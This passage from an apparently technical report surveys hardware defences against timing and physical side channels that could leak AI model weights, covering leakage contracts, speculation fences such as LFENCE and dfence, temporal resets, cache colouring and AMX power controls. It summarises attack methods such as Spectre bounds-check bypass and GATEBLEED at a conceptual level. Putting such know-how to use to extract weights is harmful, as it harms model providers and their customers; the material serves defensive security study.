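Another approach is to specify what a processor is allowed to reveal and then prove that it reveals nothing else. *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2023) does this for three processors. A processor's instruction set defines what each instruction does but not how long it takes. A leakage contract adds a list of the information each instruction may leak.

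The team illustrate the idea with a tiny processor that can add, multiply and clear a register. Adding and clearing always take one cycle, but the time for a multiplication depends on the number in the register, with a shortcut if either factor is 0 or 1. The contract therefore permits three facts to leak: whether an instruction is a multiplication and, if so, the number in the register and whether the other factor is 0 or 1. To be safe under this contract, a program that adds a secret to the register must clear the register before multiplying.

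To define when a processor satisfies its contract, take any two starting states a and b, which may differ in their secrets. Let contract(a) be everything the contract permits to leak when the processor runs from a, and let observed(a) be everything the attacker sees. The processor satisfies the contract if

contract(a) = contract(b) implies observed(a) = observed(b)

for every such pair. In other words, the attacker can never distinguish two runs that the contract treats as the same.

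A proof of this statement covers every mechanism in the circuit design, including ones nobody has recognized as a channel. The counting bound also applies, because the attacker's observations depend on the secret only through what the contract permits. If a program can produce k different permitted traces, the attacker learns at most log₂(k) bits.

The usual contract for constant-time programs permits the sequence of instructions and memory addresses to leak. A dense layer has only one sequence, so k is 1 and the leakage is zero. The mixture-of-experts layer in the earlier example picks four of 128 experts, which gives 10,668,000 possible combinations. On a processor that satisfied the contract, each such layer could leak up to 23.3 bits per token about the text and the weights combined.

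Wang and colleagues built a tool called LeaVe that searches for these proofs automatically, and its hardest cases took less than 25 hours. All three processors were open-source designs using RISC-V, an open instruction set. The proofs assume an attacker who can observe only the time at which each instruction finishes, so they don't cover leaks through power use or radiation. They measure time in clock cycles, so they don't rule out leaks through changes in clock speed. Applying the method to a commercial accelerator would require its circuit design, which the manufacturer normally keeps secret.

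A hardware contract also doesn't ensure that software respects it. In *SoK: The Constant Time Model*, Brumley (2026) finds a recurring gap between what constant-time models protect and what specifications assume, and uses it to find a leak in the loading of private keys, before the protected calculation starts. He confirmed the leak in OpenSSL and BoringSSL, two widely used encryption libraries. A neural network could have a similar leak if its matrix multiplication were carefully written but relied on unchecked code to load or convert the weights.

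### Removing what carries the information

Without a contract, a defender can still get a bound by making sure that nothing the victim did survives until the attacker runs. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, explain why this doesn't require anyone to know how long instructions take. They treat the time of each instruction as

time = f(microarchitectural state)

where f is a fixed but unknown function. If the system resets the state to the same value before the attacker's turn, f gives the same answer whatever the victim did. When two programs run at the same moment, there is no gap in which to reset anything, so the system has to give each its own part of the hardware instead.

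This argument depends on three assumptions about the hardware, which Heiser and colleagues state. The hardware must offer ways to reset or divide its state, those ways must work, and they must cover all the state that affects timing. The last assumption again requires a complete list, because one forgotten buffer would break the bound. *Systematic Prevention* instead resets everything except a short list of items that a program needs to continue. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because erasing something a program needs will probably crash it, whereas a designer who leaves a buffer off a list of leaks may never find out.

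*Time Protection* proposed these mechanisms for operating systems in 2018. In 2023, *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* gave a formal model of them, designed to fit existing proofs about seL4, a small operating-system kernel. It noted that seL4 had a proof against leaks through stored data but that no equivalent yet existed for timing.

Even a perfect reset leaves some channels open. Heiser and colleagues exclude physical channels and competition for the links between cores, where one program can slow another without leaving any state behind. Heat does persist, but no instruction can return a warm chip to its earlier temperature.

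### Reducing what the observer can distinguish

Given the counting bound, one approach is to leave the leaks in place and make k small. A server can keep k small for a remote client by releasing replies only at certain fixed times. For example, *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, by Zhang, Askarov and Myers, reports a limit of 850 bits over 100,000 requests, or 0.0085 bit per request, with about 30% more delay.

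Issa and colleagues show that adding random delays, which seems like a simpler way to obscure what the observer sees, can work badly. They consider a remote login that sends one packet for each keystroke, so the gaps between packets give clues about what the user typed. Suppose the user sends an average of one packet per second and will accept an average delay of one second. Holding each packet for an independent random time then gives a maximal leakage of 2.9 bits per second.

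The alternative is to collect packets and release them together every two seconds, with at most 19 in a batch. The observer sees a batch size from 0 to 19, so k is 20 and the limit is 4.3 bits per batch, or 2.2 bits per second. The average delay is the same as in the random scheme. Releasing at most 127 packets every minute would limit the leak to 7 bits a minute but raise the average delay to 30 seconds. The random scheme can't get below 1.4 bits per second, however long the packets wait.

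Bounding leakage through unlisted channels assumes that everything the observer sees passes through a point the defender controls. This holds for network replies, at least when the client has no other access. A co-resident attacker, as in GATEBLEED, bypasses that point, and a server can't round off its radio emissions the way it rounds off its response times.

### Limiting the number of observations

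A defender can also limit n, the number of observations. Backes and Köpf give the example of a session key, which an attacker can measure at most once per use before the system replaces it. If each use leaks at most one bit and the system replaces a 256-bit key after 20 uses, the attacker still has at least 236 bits of uncertainty about the key.

Weights are much harder to replace. A provider may use the same ones for months and run copies of them on thousands of machines, and observations of any copy count towards the same total. A limit on queries per customer doesn't help if customers can share what they record. A bound on the total assumes that the defender can count every observation, including those by unknown people, but somebody recording with an antenna leaves no entry in a log.

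Limiting n also gives no bound unless each observation has its own limit. Counting the bits in a physical trace gives a limit, but a very large one. *BarraCUDA*'s traces have 400,000 samples each, so at eight bits per sample the limit is 3.2 million bits per trace, and 5,000 traces could hold a billion 16-bit weights. Real attacks have needed far more traces to recover far fewer weights, because nearly all of those bits are noise or unrelated to the weights. But this is evidence only about attacks so far, and to turn it into a bound, the defender would have to prove how little of each trace depends on the weights.

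## Speculation fences and serial execution

Processors get much of their speed from overlap. They work on several instructions at once, start some of them out of order, and guess the result of a test before finishing it. Many known side channels depend on this overlap, so a defender might hope to stop them all, including unlisted ones, by making the hardware do one thing at a time. The usual tool is a speculation fence, an instruction that holds back later instructions until earlier ones have finished. (A temporal fence does a different job, resetting leftover state when the processor switches between users.)

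### How a bounds check fails

Suppose a language-model server has a table with 50,000 rows, one for each piece of text in the model's vocabulary. Each request lists the row numbers it needs, and the server checks that each number is within the table before reading that row. Without this check, if a request listed a row past the end, the server would read whatever comes next in memory, such as another customer's data.

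The check can take hundreds of cycles if the processor has to fetch the table's size from main memory. Instead of waiting, the processor predicts the result. After many valid requests, it predicts that the next one will also pass and starts reading the row. If the row number is invalid, the processor has read memory beyond the table. It discards the value when the check fails, so the attacker never sees it directly.

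The value leaks if the program uses it to choose a second address. The processor then copies the data at that address into the cache, where it remains after the processor discards everything else. *You Shall Not Bypass* (Oleksenko, Trach and colleagues, 2018) explains that cache attacks reveal addresses but not the values stored there, so the attacker needs the second access, which acts as a transmitter, to encode the secret in an address. Researchers call this attack a bounds-check bypass, or Spectre variant 1.

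A fence between the check and the first read makes the processor finish the check before it starts the read. If the check fails, the read never happens.

### What LFENCE orders

The standard fence on Intel and AMD processors is LFENCE. According to *LFENCE*, an online copy of Intel's description, the instruction doesn't execute until all earlier instructions have completed locally, and no later instruction begins to execute, even speculatively, until it completes. LFENCE doesn't block some other activity.

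| Activity | Does LFENCE hold it back? |
|---|---|
| Executing later instructions, including speculatively | Yes |
| Fetching the code of later instructions from memory | No |
| Making earlier writes visible to the rest of the system | No |
| Copying data into the cache in case a program needs it | No |

Prefetchers are circuits that predict which data a program will need next and load it into the cache. This can happen at any time and isn't tied to instruction execution. Most prefetchers base their predictions on the pattern of addresses, so they reveal nothing about the values stored there. But some newer ones look for values in the data that resemble addresses and then fetch from those addresses, which can leak the data even if no instruction uses it. *dfence* (Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a new kind of fence, excludes attacks on these newer prefetchers from its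 guarantees.

Before Spectre, Intel's documentation described LFENCE only as a way to keep memory reads in order. Oleksenko and colleagues report that, after Spectre, Intel revealed that LFENCE holds back all later instructions. A defender who uses a fence therefore relies on the manufacturer's account of the hardware, as with other undocumented features.

### Delaying only the dangerous values

LFENCE delays every later instruction, although most don't involve the secret. One alternative is an artificial data dependency, which works because a processor can't calculate with a number it doesn't have yet.

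Suppose the program reads the value 13 (1101 in binary), and the bounds check produces the number 6 (0110). The exclusive or of the two is 1011, and taking the exclusive or with 6 again gives back 1101. The value hasn't changed, but the processor had to wait for the check to produce the 6. Instructions that use the value therefore wait too, while unrelated ones continue.

A version with less overhead uses the numbers being compared instead of the comparison's result. Oleksenko and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee the right order. The remaining window would probably last only one or two cycles, but an attacker who found a reliable way to delay the comparison could widen it.

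Speculative load hardening (SLH) also uses the result of the check, but turns it into a mask that is all ones if the processor predicted correctly and all zeros if it didn't. Applying the mask to 13 gives 1101 AND 1111 = 1101 after a correct prediction and 1101 AND 0000 = 0000 after a wrong one. A mistaken read therefore produces zero instead of the secret. The original version masked only the addresses or values of memory reads. Researchers later found that other instructions could also leak and extended the masking to them.

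SLH can't detect every kind of wrong guess. Suppose a program overwrites a secret with zero and then reads the same location. The processor may guess that the two addresses differ, do the read first, and get the secret. No branch is involved, so the software has no check from which to build a mask. A fence after every branch can miss this leak for the same reason. Intel's Speculative Store Bypass Disable (SSBD) setting turns off this kind of guess.

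The new instruction, dfence, covers both cases. It names one register, and the processor withholds that register's value from later instructions until the value is no longer speculative. Instructions that don't need the value can continue. Davoli and colleagues added dfence to Proteus, a simulated RISC-V processor, and estimate that the faster of their two designs would increase the chip's area by 2.5%.

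They also wrote a checker that decides whether a program has enough fences. It labels each variable public or secret twice, once for normal execution and once for speculative execution. A value just loaded from memory is always speculatively secret, because the processor might have read the wrong location. The checker rejects any program that uses such a value as an address or branch condition before a fence. The team proved that, in their model, accepted programs don't leak secrets through addresses or branch conditions.

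The team ran 40 deliberately unsafe programs and 40 protected ones on the simulated processor, testing each program with two different secrets. Twenty of the unsafe programs produced different internal signals for the two secrets, and none of the protected ones did. One version of the test compared every signal in the processor except those known to be invisible to an attacker. This version could have caught a leak that nobody had listed, but only for the secrets the team tried.

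### What fences cost

The cost depends mostly on how many fences a program has.

| Defence | Workload | Average extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| LFENCE after every conditional branch | Phoenix data-processing programs, Intel processor | 440% |
| Data dependencies or original SLH | The same | About 60% |
| Fences throughout | SPEC2017 general software | About 300% |
| Extended SLH on all branches | The same | About 150% |
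| Ordinary fences where the checker requires them | Seven cryptographic programs, simulated RISC-V | 1.67% |
| Selective SLH with SSBD | The same | 13.53% |
| dfence where the checker requires it | The same | −0.23% |

The Phoenix results come from Oleksenko and colleagues, and the cryptographic results from Davoli and colleagues, who also cite the SPEC2017 figures from earlier research.

In the Phoenix tests, the unprotected programs completed about 2.3 instructions per cycle. A fence after every branch cut this to about 0.5, which alone would make a program take 4.6 times as long. The fences also add instructions, and the programs took 5.4 times as long overall. With SLH, the rate fell only to about 2 instructions per cycle, so most of its 60% slowdown must come from the added instructions.

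On average, dfence gave a slight speed-up, but its worst case was 1.76% slower. Davoli and colleagues suggest that the speed-up came from the processor wasting less work on wrong guesses. For SLH with SSBD, the worst case was 59.72% slower, mostly because of SSBD.

Ordinary fences had an overhead of 440% in one study and 1.67% in another, partly because the processors and programs differed, but the number of fences probably matters more. ML-KEM, an encryption standard, passed the checker with fences at 45 places in 2,665 lines of code. Davoli and colleagues also describe a separate team that designed an instruction similar to dfence and had a compiler insert it before or after memory accesses. The most conservative policies added more than 100% to the running time, so even an efficient fence slows a program considerably if the program needs it everywhere.

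None of these figures comes from a neural network. In the Phoenix tests, a program with large loops of vector arithmetic slowed down less than programs with short, tight loops. Dense matrix multiplication has few branches for the amount of arithmetic it does, so a fence after every branch would probably slow it by less than 440%. The fences would also protect less, because the processor would speculate less often.

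Manufacturers recommend selective protection. According to Davoli and colleagues, Intel and AMD aim to use as few fences as possible and advise combining them with other measures, such as retpolines, which change how a program jumps to addresses it calculates while running. The Intel and AMD documents they cite date from 2018 to 2023. Arm recommends masking array indexes against bounds-check bypass. Intel has said that software developers are responsible for preventing bounds-check bypass, according to Oleksenko and colleagues.

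### The blanket argument

The case for using fences or serial execution against unlisted channels rests on two premises:

1. Hardware leaks secrets only when operations overlap or run out of order.
2. Fences or serial execution remove all such overlap.

Both are false. If they were true, nothing would leak, and the defender wouldn't need a list of channels. A narrower version of the argument does work.

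A program may read some secrets only because the processor guessed wrong, such as data past the end of a table. If a fence stops the read, no later operation on that processor can depend on the secret's value, whether the transmitter would have been a cache, a power state or something not yet discovered. The attacker sees the same thing whatever the secret is, so the leakage of this secret through this path is zero.

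The Spectre variant of GATEBLEED used a bounds-check bypass to read the secret and AMX to transmit it. Kalyanapu and colleagues also tried the attack with AVX-512, an older vector unit that takes only about 150 cycles to wake up, and that version leaked far more slowly. An LFENCE between the bounds check and the secret read would have blocked both versions. A developer could have added that fence in 2018, before any processor with AMX was on sale, and it would have protected the code against the AMX version too.

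Because dfence withholds a secret from later instructions only after the processor has read it, the secret still enters the chip, where it could affect power use or a prefetcher that inspects data. The checker also requires dfence only before uses on a list, which by default contains memory addresses and branch conditions. If multiplication time also depended on the inputs, a program could pass the checker and still leak. Davoli and colleagues explain how to add such instructions to the list, but someone has to know about them first. Selective fences therefore get much of their saving by relying on a list, which a blanket defence is supposed to avoid.

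The narrower argument also applies only to data that the program wouldn't normally read, and inference on a dense model normally reads every weight. Fences in the code that handles requests can stop an attacker from tricking the server into reading weights by mistake, but fences in the matrix multiplication can't stop the effects of reading and using those weights correctly.

### Leaks from correctly ordered execution

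Several published attacks work even if every instruction finishes before the next one starts.

In GATEBLEED's membership test, the early exit that lets the processor power-gate AMX is part of the model's normal execution, not the result of a misprediction. A fence can delay the next instruction, but it can't make an early exit use AMX for as long as a full run of the model.

Kalyanapu and colleagues write that the leak "operates without speculation" and so undermines LFENCE. They infer this from the cause of the delay. Their paper reports no experiment with LFENCE, and they didn't vary fences when looking for that cause. The inference is sound for the membership attack but too broad for their Spectre variant, which a correctly placed LFENCE should stop.

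Dizani and colleagues describe THOR as a non-speculative attack that detects zero weights from the speed of AMX. They suspect that AMX has its own clock, which takes time to catch up with the core's after an idle period and takes longer for some values than for others. Asher and colleagues also found that the timing depended on zeros with the processor's frequency locked. A fence after each multiplication would make the next instruction wait for the multiplication to finish, but wouldn't make every multiplication take the same time.

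Running instructions serially can expose timing differences that overlap would have hidden. Suppose a multiplication takes 10 cycles if a weight is zero and 16 if it isn't, and the processor also spends 50 cycles fetching unrelated data. If the two operations fully overlap, they take 50 cycles in total whatever the weight is, but running them serially takes 60 cycles for a zero weight and 66 for any other.

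| | Weight is zero | Weight is not zero |
|---|---|---|
| Both operations at once | 50 cycles | 50 cycles |
| One after the other | 60 cycles | 66 cycles |

When the operations overlap, the slower one determines the total time, so the weight makes no difference. Putting a fence between them adds the six cycles to the total. These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever a fixed delay hides a variable one, so a fence could create a timing leak in a program that didn't have one.

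Kraken recovers weights from the energy a processor uses to flip bits. The processor uses this energy whether or not it does anything else at the same time. Davoli and colleagues explicitly exclude power use, radiation and changes in clock frequency from the attacks that dfence is meant to stop.

The amount of computation can also leak information. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* describes an earlier attack on AI agents running on Android devices. Early exits and other shortcuts gave training records different patterns of energy use, and an ordinary program on the device could read the energy measurements. The attacker could also make the attack easier by adding records to the training data beforehand. Even if the layers ran in strict order, the model would use less energy when it skipped some of them.

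HyperTheft relies on encrypted memory producing the same ciphertext when a program writes the same value again. A fence may affect when the second write happens, but not whether the two ciphertexts match.

These attacks show that leakage doesn't require overlapping execution and that fences don't put even a weak limit on total leakage. An early exit that reveals one bit to a co-resident attacker can reveal the same bit with a fence after every instruction.

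### Overlap that fences leave in place

The other premise fails because LFENCE controls only the execution of instructions on one core. Prefetchers keep working, and so do other cores, which may share a cache and a memory connection with the model. Fences in the model's program don't stop another customer's instructions from running on those cores.

Speculative execution can also bypass a fence. Many jumps go to an address that the program calculates while running, and the processor predicts that address. Davoli and colleagues warn that an attacker who influences the prediction can send the processor to a different part of the program, past the fence. They therefore require separate protection for such jumps, and manufacturers combine fences with retpolines for the same reason.

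A single instruction can do many operations in parallel, even when instructions run one at a time. AMX, for example, can do 512 multiplications per cycle on 16-bit floating-point numbers and 1,024 on 8-bit integers. A processor that did only one multiplication per cycle would remove this overlap, but its peak speed would be at least 512 times lower.

### Instructions, jobs and requests

"Serial execution" can mean running instructions, GPU jobs or customer requests one at a time. These remove different kinds of overlap.

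| What runs one at a time | Overlap removed | Overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions on a processor core | Speculative and out-of-order execution | Other cores, prefetchers, arithmetic inside one instruction |
| Jobs on a GPU | Two programs competing for the GPU at the same moment | Thousands of threads within each job |
| Requests to a model | Different customers' inputs in one calculation | All the parallel work for a single input |

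Serial execution has the same drawbacks already described for fences. It is also hard to apply to GPUs, which get most of their speed from running many threads at once. Running only one thread at a time would leave nearly all of the hardware idle, although keeping instructions in order within each thread would preserve most of the parallelism.

Running jobs one at a time prevents them from slowing each other by competing for the same memory connection or arithmetic unit. But the attack by Kim and colleagues depended on jobs taking turns, because it identified models from the lengths of their turns on a GPU. Letting each job finish before starting the next would remove the short turns, but a waiting customer could still measure how long the previous job took. A job might also leave data in a cache or change the GPU's clock speed for the next one.

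How much throughput is lost by running jobs one at a time depends on how fully each job uses the GPU. Suppose two jobs each take ten seconds alone and use 40% of every resource. Running them together could at best finish both in ten seconds, whereas running them in turn would take 20 seconds and halve the throughput. If each job could fill the GPU by itself, running them in turn would reduce throughput very little.

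Processing requests serially is usually much less efficient than batching them. A language model generates text one token at a time, and the hardware has to read the weights from memory for each token. Servers therefore batch requests so that one reading of the weights serves all of them.

Suppose a model has 8 billion 16-bit weights, which take up 16 gigabytes, and the GPU reads 3.2 terabytes per second. Each request also has its own 0.5 gigabytes of stored context, which the GPU has to read separately.

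| | One request | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Data to read per step | 16.5 GB | 32 GB |
| Time per step | 5.2 ms | 10 ms |
| Pieces of text per second, all requests | 194 | 3,200 |

On these assumptions, giving up batching would reduce the server's output by 94%, so the provider would need about 16 times as many GPUs to serve the same number of customers. Arithmetic isn't the bottleneck, because one step for one request takes about 16 billion operations, which a GPU capable of 1,000 trillion per second could do in 0.016 milliseconds. Batching helps less when the model reads a long prompt, because the GPU can process many of the prompt's tokens at once and use its arithmetic units more fully. The actual loss therefore depends on the model, the context length and the mix of requests.

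Running requests serially stops one customer's input from directly affecting the computation for another. When a mixture-of-experts model processes requests in a batch, two of them can compete for the same expert, so one customer's response time might depend on the other's text. But serial requests have to queue, and if the request ahead takes two seconds for one kind of input and five for another, the next customer can tell which kind it was from the wait. Separating customers also doesn't remove differences in how the model responds to records it was trained on, which an attacker can look for by sending their own queries.

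### Whether serial execution helps a probe

Parallel work creates noise for someone recording power or radiation, so running less at once could make weights easier to recover. In the earlier example of 1,000 calculations running at once, the attacker needed about 25,000 traces. If only the calculation under attack ran, 25 would be enough. These figures assume a perfect probe and equal, independent calculations, so they show only the direction of the effect and its maximum size.

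The closest measurement is the batch test in *BarraCUDA*, where reducing the batch from 16 inputs to one lowered the number of traces by 40%, far less than the 16-fold reduction the simple model suggests. The difference might be greater on a large GPU, which could run the whole batch at once.

Batching can also help an attacker who, as in *Kraken*, combines products that share a weight but have different known inputs. If the attacker supplies the whole batch, running requests one at a time would remove this advantage. But if 15 of the 16 inputs in a batch come from other users, the attacker can't predict their products, which are mostly noise that serial execution would remove. In the batching example, serial execution would also give the attacker more recordings, because the GPU would complete 194 steps per second instead of 100.

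Fences might also help a probe by adding fixed pauses between instructions, which could make traces easier to align and stop neighbouring signals from running together. They would also lengthen each run, so the attacker would collect fewer traces per hour. These effects are inferred, since the Phoenix study measured only speed and instruction counts, and the dfence study left out physical attacks. A defender who adds fences to inference should measure power and radiation again, because tests of the original program may no longer apply.

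## Resetting and partitioning shared hardware

A temporal fence resets the microarchitectural state that one user's program leaves on a processor core before the next user's program starts. It empties the cache, the branch predictors and anything else on the core that affects timing, so the next program should run at the same speed whatever the previous one did. A speculation fence, such as LFENCE, only makes later instructions wait for earlier ones. If a model copies data into the cache at the end of its turn, an LFENCE waits for the copy to finish, but the data is still in the cache when the next user's program starts.

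Neither fence can replace the other. A temporal fence acts only at a switch between users, so it can't stop a processor from reading past the end of a table after mispredicting a branch. It would clear the traces of that read before another program on the core could look for them. But if the server kept the core until its next reply, a remote client might still detect the traces in that reply's timing.

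### Using every reset that processors offered

By 2016, commercial processors had instructions for clearing some of their state. *Your Processor Leaks Information* tested whether an operating system could stop timing leaks by using all of these instructions. The team built covert channels through five components on three Intel and three Arm processors dating from 2012 to 2015. A sender and a receiver took turns on one core, and at each switch the operating system cleared or disabled everything the manufacturer allowed.

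The table gives the results for two of the processors, in bits per turn. The numbers in brackets are the largest values that arose by chance when the team shuffled the data 1,000 times.

| Component | Intel Skylake, no resets | Intel Skylake, all resets | Arm Cortex-A53, no resets | Arm Cortex-A53, all resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data cache | 3.3 | 0.18 (0.01) | 2.8 | 0.15 (0.079) |
| Instruction cache | 0.37 | 0.18 (0.09) | 4.5 | 0.5 (0.24) |
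| Stored address translations (TLB) | 2.5 | 0.11 (0.06) | 3.4 | 0.14 (0.08) |
| Branch history | 1.0 | 1.0 (0.002) | 1.0 | 0.5 (0.02) |
| Stored jump destinations | 1.8 | 1.9 (1.2) | 1.3 | 0.15 (0.08) |

Every channel the team measured stayed above its chance value on all six processors. Branch history on the Intel chips still leaked the full bit that the sender encoded, because Intel provided no way to clear that history. The Arm chips did have an instruction for clearing branch predictors, but half a bit still leaked on the Cortex-A53. The team suspected that the instruction prefetcher kept the instruction-cache channel open, and neither manufacturer let software clear or disable it. The tests overlap, so it is hard to be sure which component was responsible. For example, a program that tests the instruction cache by jumping through it also uses the stored jump destinations.

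With turns of one millisecond, the sender gets 500 turns a second, so sending one bit per turn gives 500 bits per second. A malicious program that could read a billion 16-bit weights would need about a year to send them all at that rate. A more efficient encoding would take less time, and an accidental leak would take more.

Intel processors now have controls for clearing branch predictors. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* reports that mainstream Intel and Arm chips still held some state in predictors and prefetchers that software couldn't reset.

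### Clearing a chosen list

Researchers can add the missing reset themselves when a processor is open source. In *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020), Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues did this on Ariane, a simple core that executes instructions in order.

An operating system can try to clear the previous user's data in software by filling the cache with its own. On the Ariane processor, doing this twice at each switch reduced the data-cache channel by only about 70% and raised the switching time from 1,180 cycles to 51,877. Ariane chooses which cache entry to replace pseudo-randomly, so reading a cache's worth of data doesn't reliably replace everything.

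The team then added an instruction called fence.t. Its first version marked all entries in the two small caches and the TLB as invalid and reset the branch predictor. After this change, the test detected no leakage through three of the five channels. The data cache still leaked 10.4 millibits (thousandths of a bit) per turn, against a detection threshold of 6.0, and the instruction cache leaked 8.3, against a threshold of 4.9.

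The caches were empty, but the circuits that managed them still held information about the previous user, the sender. Suppose a cache has four slots and replaces their contents in the order 2, 0, 3, 1. If the sender caused one replacement, the first replacement by the next user, the receiver, will be in slot 0, and if the sender caused two, it will be in slot 3. The receiver therefore loses different data in each case, and some losses slow it down more than others.

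Wistoff and colleagues extended the reset to the replacement sequence, the TLB's record for choosing replacements, and the circuit that decides which part of the core uses the cache next. All five channels then measured below their thresholds. But the data cache's measurement rose from 10.4 to 33.3 millibits, and it passed only because its threshold rose from 6.0 to 39.1. The second test might therefore have missed a leak as small as the one left by the first version.

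The improved fence added about 320 cycles to each switch. At 1,000 switches a second on a 1 GHz processor, that is 0.03% of the running time. The amount of logic on the test chip stayed within 1% of the original.

### Clearing everything by default

*Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* compared clearing a short list of components, clearing a longer list, and a "microreset", which clears everything except what a program needs to continue. The table shows the results for the data cache on a later version of the same core.

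| What the fence clears | Leakage (millibits per turn) | Detection threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,629 | 0.5 |
| Short list | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Longer list | 248.4 | 10.0 |
| Everything by default (microreset) | 21.9 | 27.8 |

The longer list leaked 23 times as much as the short one. The leak appeared in some measurements but not others, depending on the state of the hardware at the start. The team traced it to the reset signal, which reached different components at different times. Suppose component A resets in cycle 1 and component B in cycle 3. In cycle 2, B can pass old information back to A, which then keeps it. A list of the right components can therefore still fail because of the order in which they reset.

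Microreset holds the reset signal for several cycles. It first writes modified data back to memory, waits for outstanding memory requests and overwrites the caches. It then clears every one-bit storage circuit on the core except the circuit that controls the reset and those that hold the program's registers and settings.

The paper concludes that microreset closed all the channels it tested. One of the ten results slightly exceeded its threshold (13.5 millibits against 13.4), but a test with no leak will occasionally exceed a 95% threshold by chance. A bigger limitation is that the attacks targeted five well-known components, so a leak through a minor component would have been hard to detect. The paper notes that the leaks left by the two lists appeared only as side effects of an attack on the data cache. An attack designed for them would presumably have extracted more.

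Microreset took no longer than the selective versions, because most components reset at the same time. The paper reports 0.4% extra chip area in its detailed results and 0.13% in its introduction. The smaller figure matches the size of the reset controller alone.

### Why the reset must take a fixed time

The time a reset takes can create a new channel. Some caches hold modified data that the processor must write to memory before clearing the cache, so the reset takes longer when more data has been modified. In the *Systematic Prevention* tests, writing back and clearing a full cache of 2,048 lines took 18,646 cycles, or about nine per line. At that rate, if a model modified 100 lines in one run and 300 in another, the next user's turn would start about 1,800 cycles later after the second run.

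Without a correction, this channel leaked nearly its theoretical maximum of 8 bits per turn, far more than the cache had leaked without any fence. The team closed it by making every switch last 22,000 cycles, slightly longer than the measured worst case of 21,755.

This padding accounts for most of the overhead. It added almost 21,000 cycles to each switch, or 2.1% of the running time at 1,000 switches a second and 1 GHz. A cache that sends every change to memory immediately has nothing to write back, and the overhead was 0.3% on the version of the core with such a cache. Switching less often reduces the overhead proportionally, so a provider could group programs that trust one another and reset only between groups.

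### Cores that reorder instructions

Faster processors are harder to reset because programs need some of their hidden state. A core that executes instructions out of order has more physical registers than the program can name, so it keeps a table of which physical register holds the value of each named register. Its contents depend on past execution and can affect timing, so a temporal fence should clear the table, but without it the core can't tell which registers hold the program's data.

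*fence.t.s* solves this by having software save the registers to memory before the reset and reload them afterwards. The team tested it on the OpenC910, a commercial RISC-V core whose design is public. The core already had instructions for clearing its caches and predictors, so the team had to add only one, which clears the remaining storage circuits. This addition did not notably change the chip's area.

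In one test, standard benchmarks ran alongside an idle program, with the processor switching between them every 10 million cycles. The benchmarks slowed by an average of 1.0%, and by less than 1.6% in the worst case. The fence itself took 15,000 cycles including padding, or 0.15% of each turn, so most of the slowdown probably came from refilling the caches and retraining the predictors. If each switch still added the same delay, turns ten times shorter would raise the slowdown to about 10%. The fence would add less slowdown alongside a busy program, which would have pushed out much of the benchmark's cached data anyway.

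The paper's security evidence doesn't fully support its claim that fence.t.s closes all timing channels on the core. The reported measurements cover three components (the data cache, the instruction cache and the branch history), and all three were below their thresholds. The team chose 15,000 cycles of padding because that was enough in every test, but did not prove that no switch could take longer.

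### From measurements to a bound

Resetting hardware can support a proven bound if three premises hold:

1. Each switch resets all state that depends on past execution and can affect later timing.
2. The next user's turn starts at a time that doesn't depend on what the previous user did.
3. Users never share, at the same moment or later, anything that the switch doesn't reset.

The next user can then see only one possible outcome, so by the counting bound the leakage is log₂(1), or zero bits. The bound also covers leakage through components that nobody has recognised as channels, as long as the reset reaches them.

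Large caches outside the core are too slow to clear at every switch, so the operating system divides them by cache colouring. The physical address of a piece of data determines which part of the cache it can use, and the operating system chooses the addresses. Suppose a cache has four sections, numbered 0 to 3, and memory page *n* always goes to section *n* mod 4. If one customer gets pages 0, 1, 4, 5 and so on, and another gets pages 2, 3, 6, 7 and so on, neither can push out the other's data, but each can use only half of the cache.

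*Proving the Absence* combines these measures in a proof checked by the computer program Isabelle/HOL. The proof divides the hardware into state that a switch can reset, state that the system can partition, and the clock. It assumes that a running program may leave its secrets anywhere in the resettable state or its own partition, so it doesn't have to describe how caches or predictors work, which manufacturers deliberately leave unspecified. It also covers every possible order of memory accesses within a stated set of addresses.

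The team proved that if those addresses always belong to the current user's partition, and each switch performs the reset and padding correctly, no secret remains where the next user can observe it. An earlier design tried to hide the operating system's shared data by loading it into the cache at every switch. The team found this wasn't enough, and that the system must remove such data from the cache or avoid sharing it.

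The proof covers a single core that runs one thread at a time. The team had not finished connecting it to the existing proofs about seL4, so it doesn't yet show that a complete operating system is free of timing channels. It also assumes that the hardware meets the model's requirements. The theorem doesn't cover state that affects timing but is neither resettable nor partitioned, such as temperature and possibly power controls. If the circuit that tracks how long AMX has been idle is outside the core's reset, a temporal fence would leave it running.

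Scheduled turns must also start at fixed times. The existing seL4 proofs use turns of fixed length, so the next turn doesn't start sooner when a program finishes early. A perfect reset between turns would not have stopped the GPU attack by Kim and colleagues, which relied on turns of varying length.

Resets can't separate programs that run at the same time. Some processors run two threads on one core, and both threads must then belong to the same user. The time-protection design switches all cores to the same user at once, so that users on separate cores don't compete for the memory connection. This wastes capacity whenever that user can't keep all the cores busy.

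### Controlling AMX's power state

GATEBLEED concerns a chip that manufacturers had to protect when it was already on sale. Kalyanapu and colleagues proposed either keeping AMX in one power state or resetting it at every switch, but Lenovo changed its servers' firmware instead.

The defences have to deal with attacks launched against models from the same core, the remote attack that uses Spectre, and a third form called the magnifier. The magnifier lets a program with only a coarse clock, such as a browser script, detect a tiny delay. The attacker waits until AMX is about to power down. A 200-cycle delay then pushes AMX into a colder state, which adds about 11,000 cycles to the next AMX instruction.

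The costs in the table come from the 2025 paper by Kalyanapu and colleagues, and the last column comes from their 2026 account.

| Measure | Extra power | Extra running time | Attacks left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMX held warm | Up to 12% | None reported | None |
| AMX held in its first cold stage | 8.1% | 2.5% | Magnifier and remote; attacks on models partly |
| AMX held in its second cold stage | 5% | 11.1% | Magnifier and remote, both partly |
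| AMX held fully off between uses | None | 35% | None |
| AMX reset at each switch | Under 2% to 11.6% | Under 2% to 30% | Magnifier and remote |
| Lenovo's firmware | Not reported | Not reported | Attacks on models and magnifier; remote partly |

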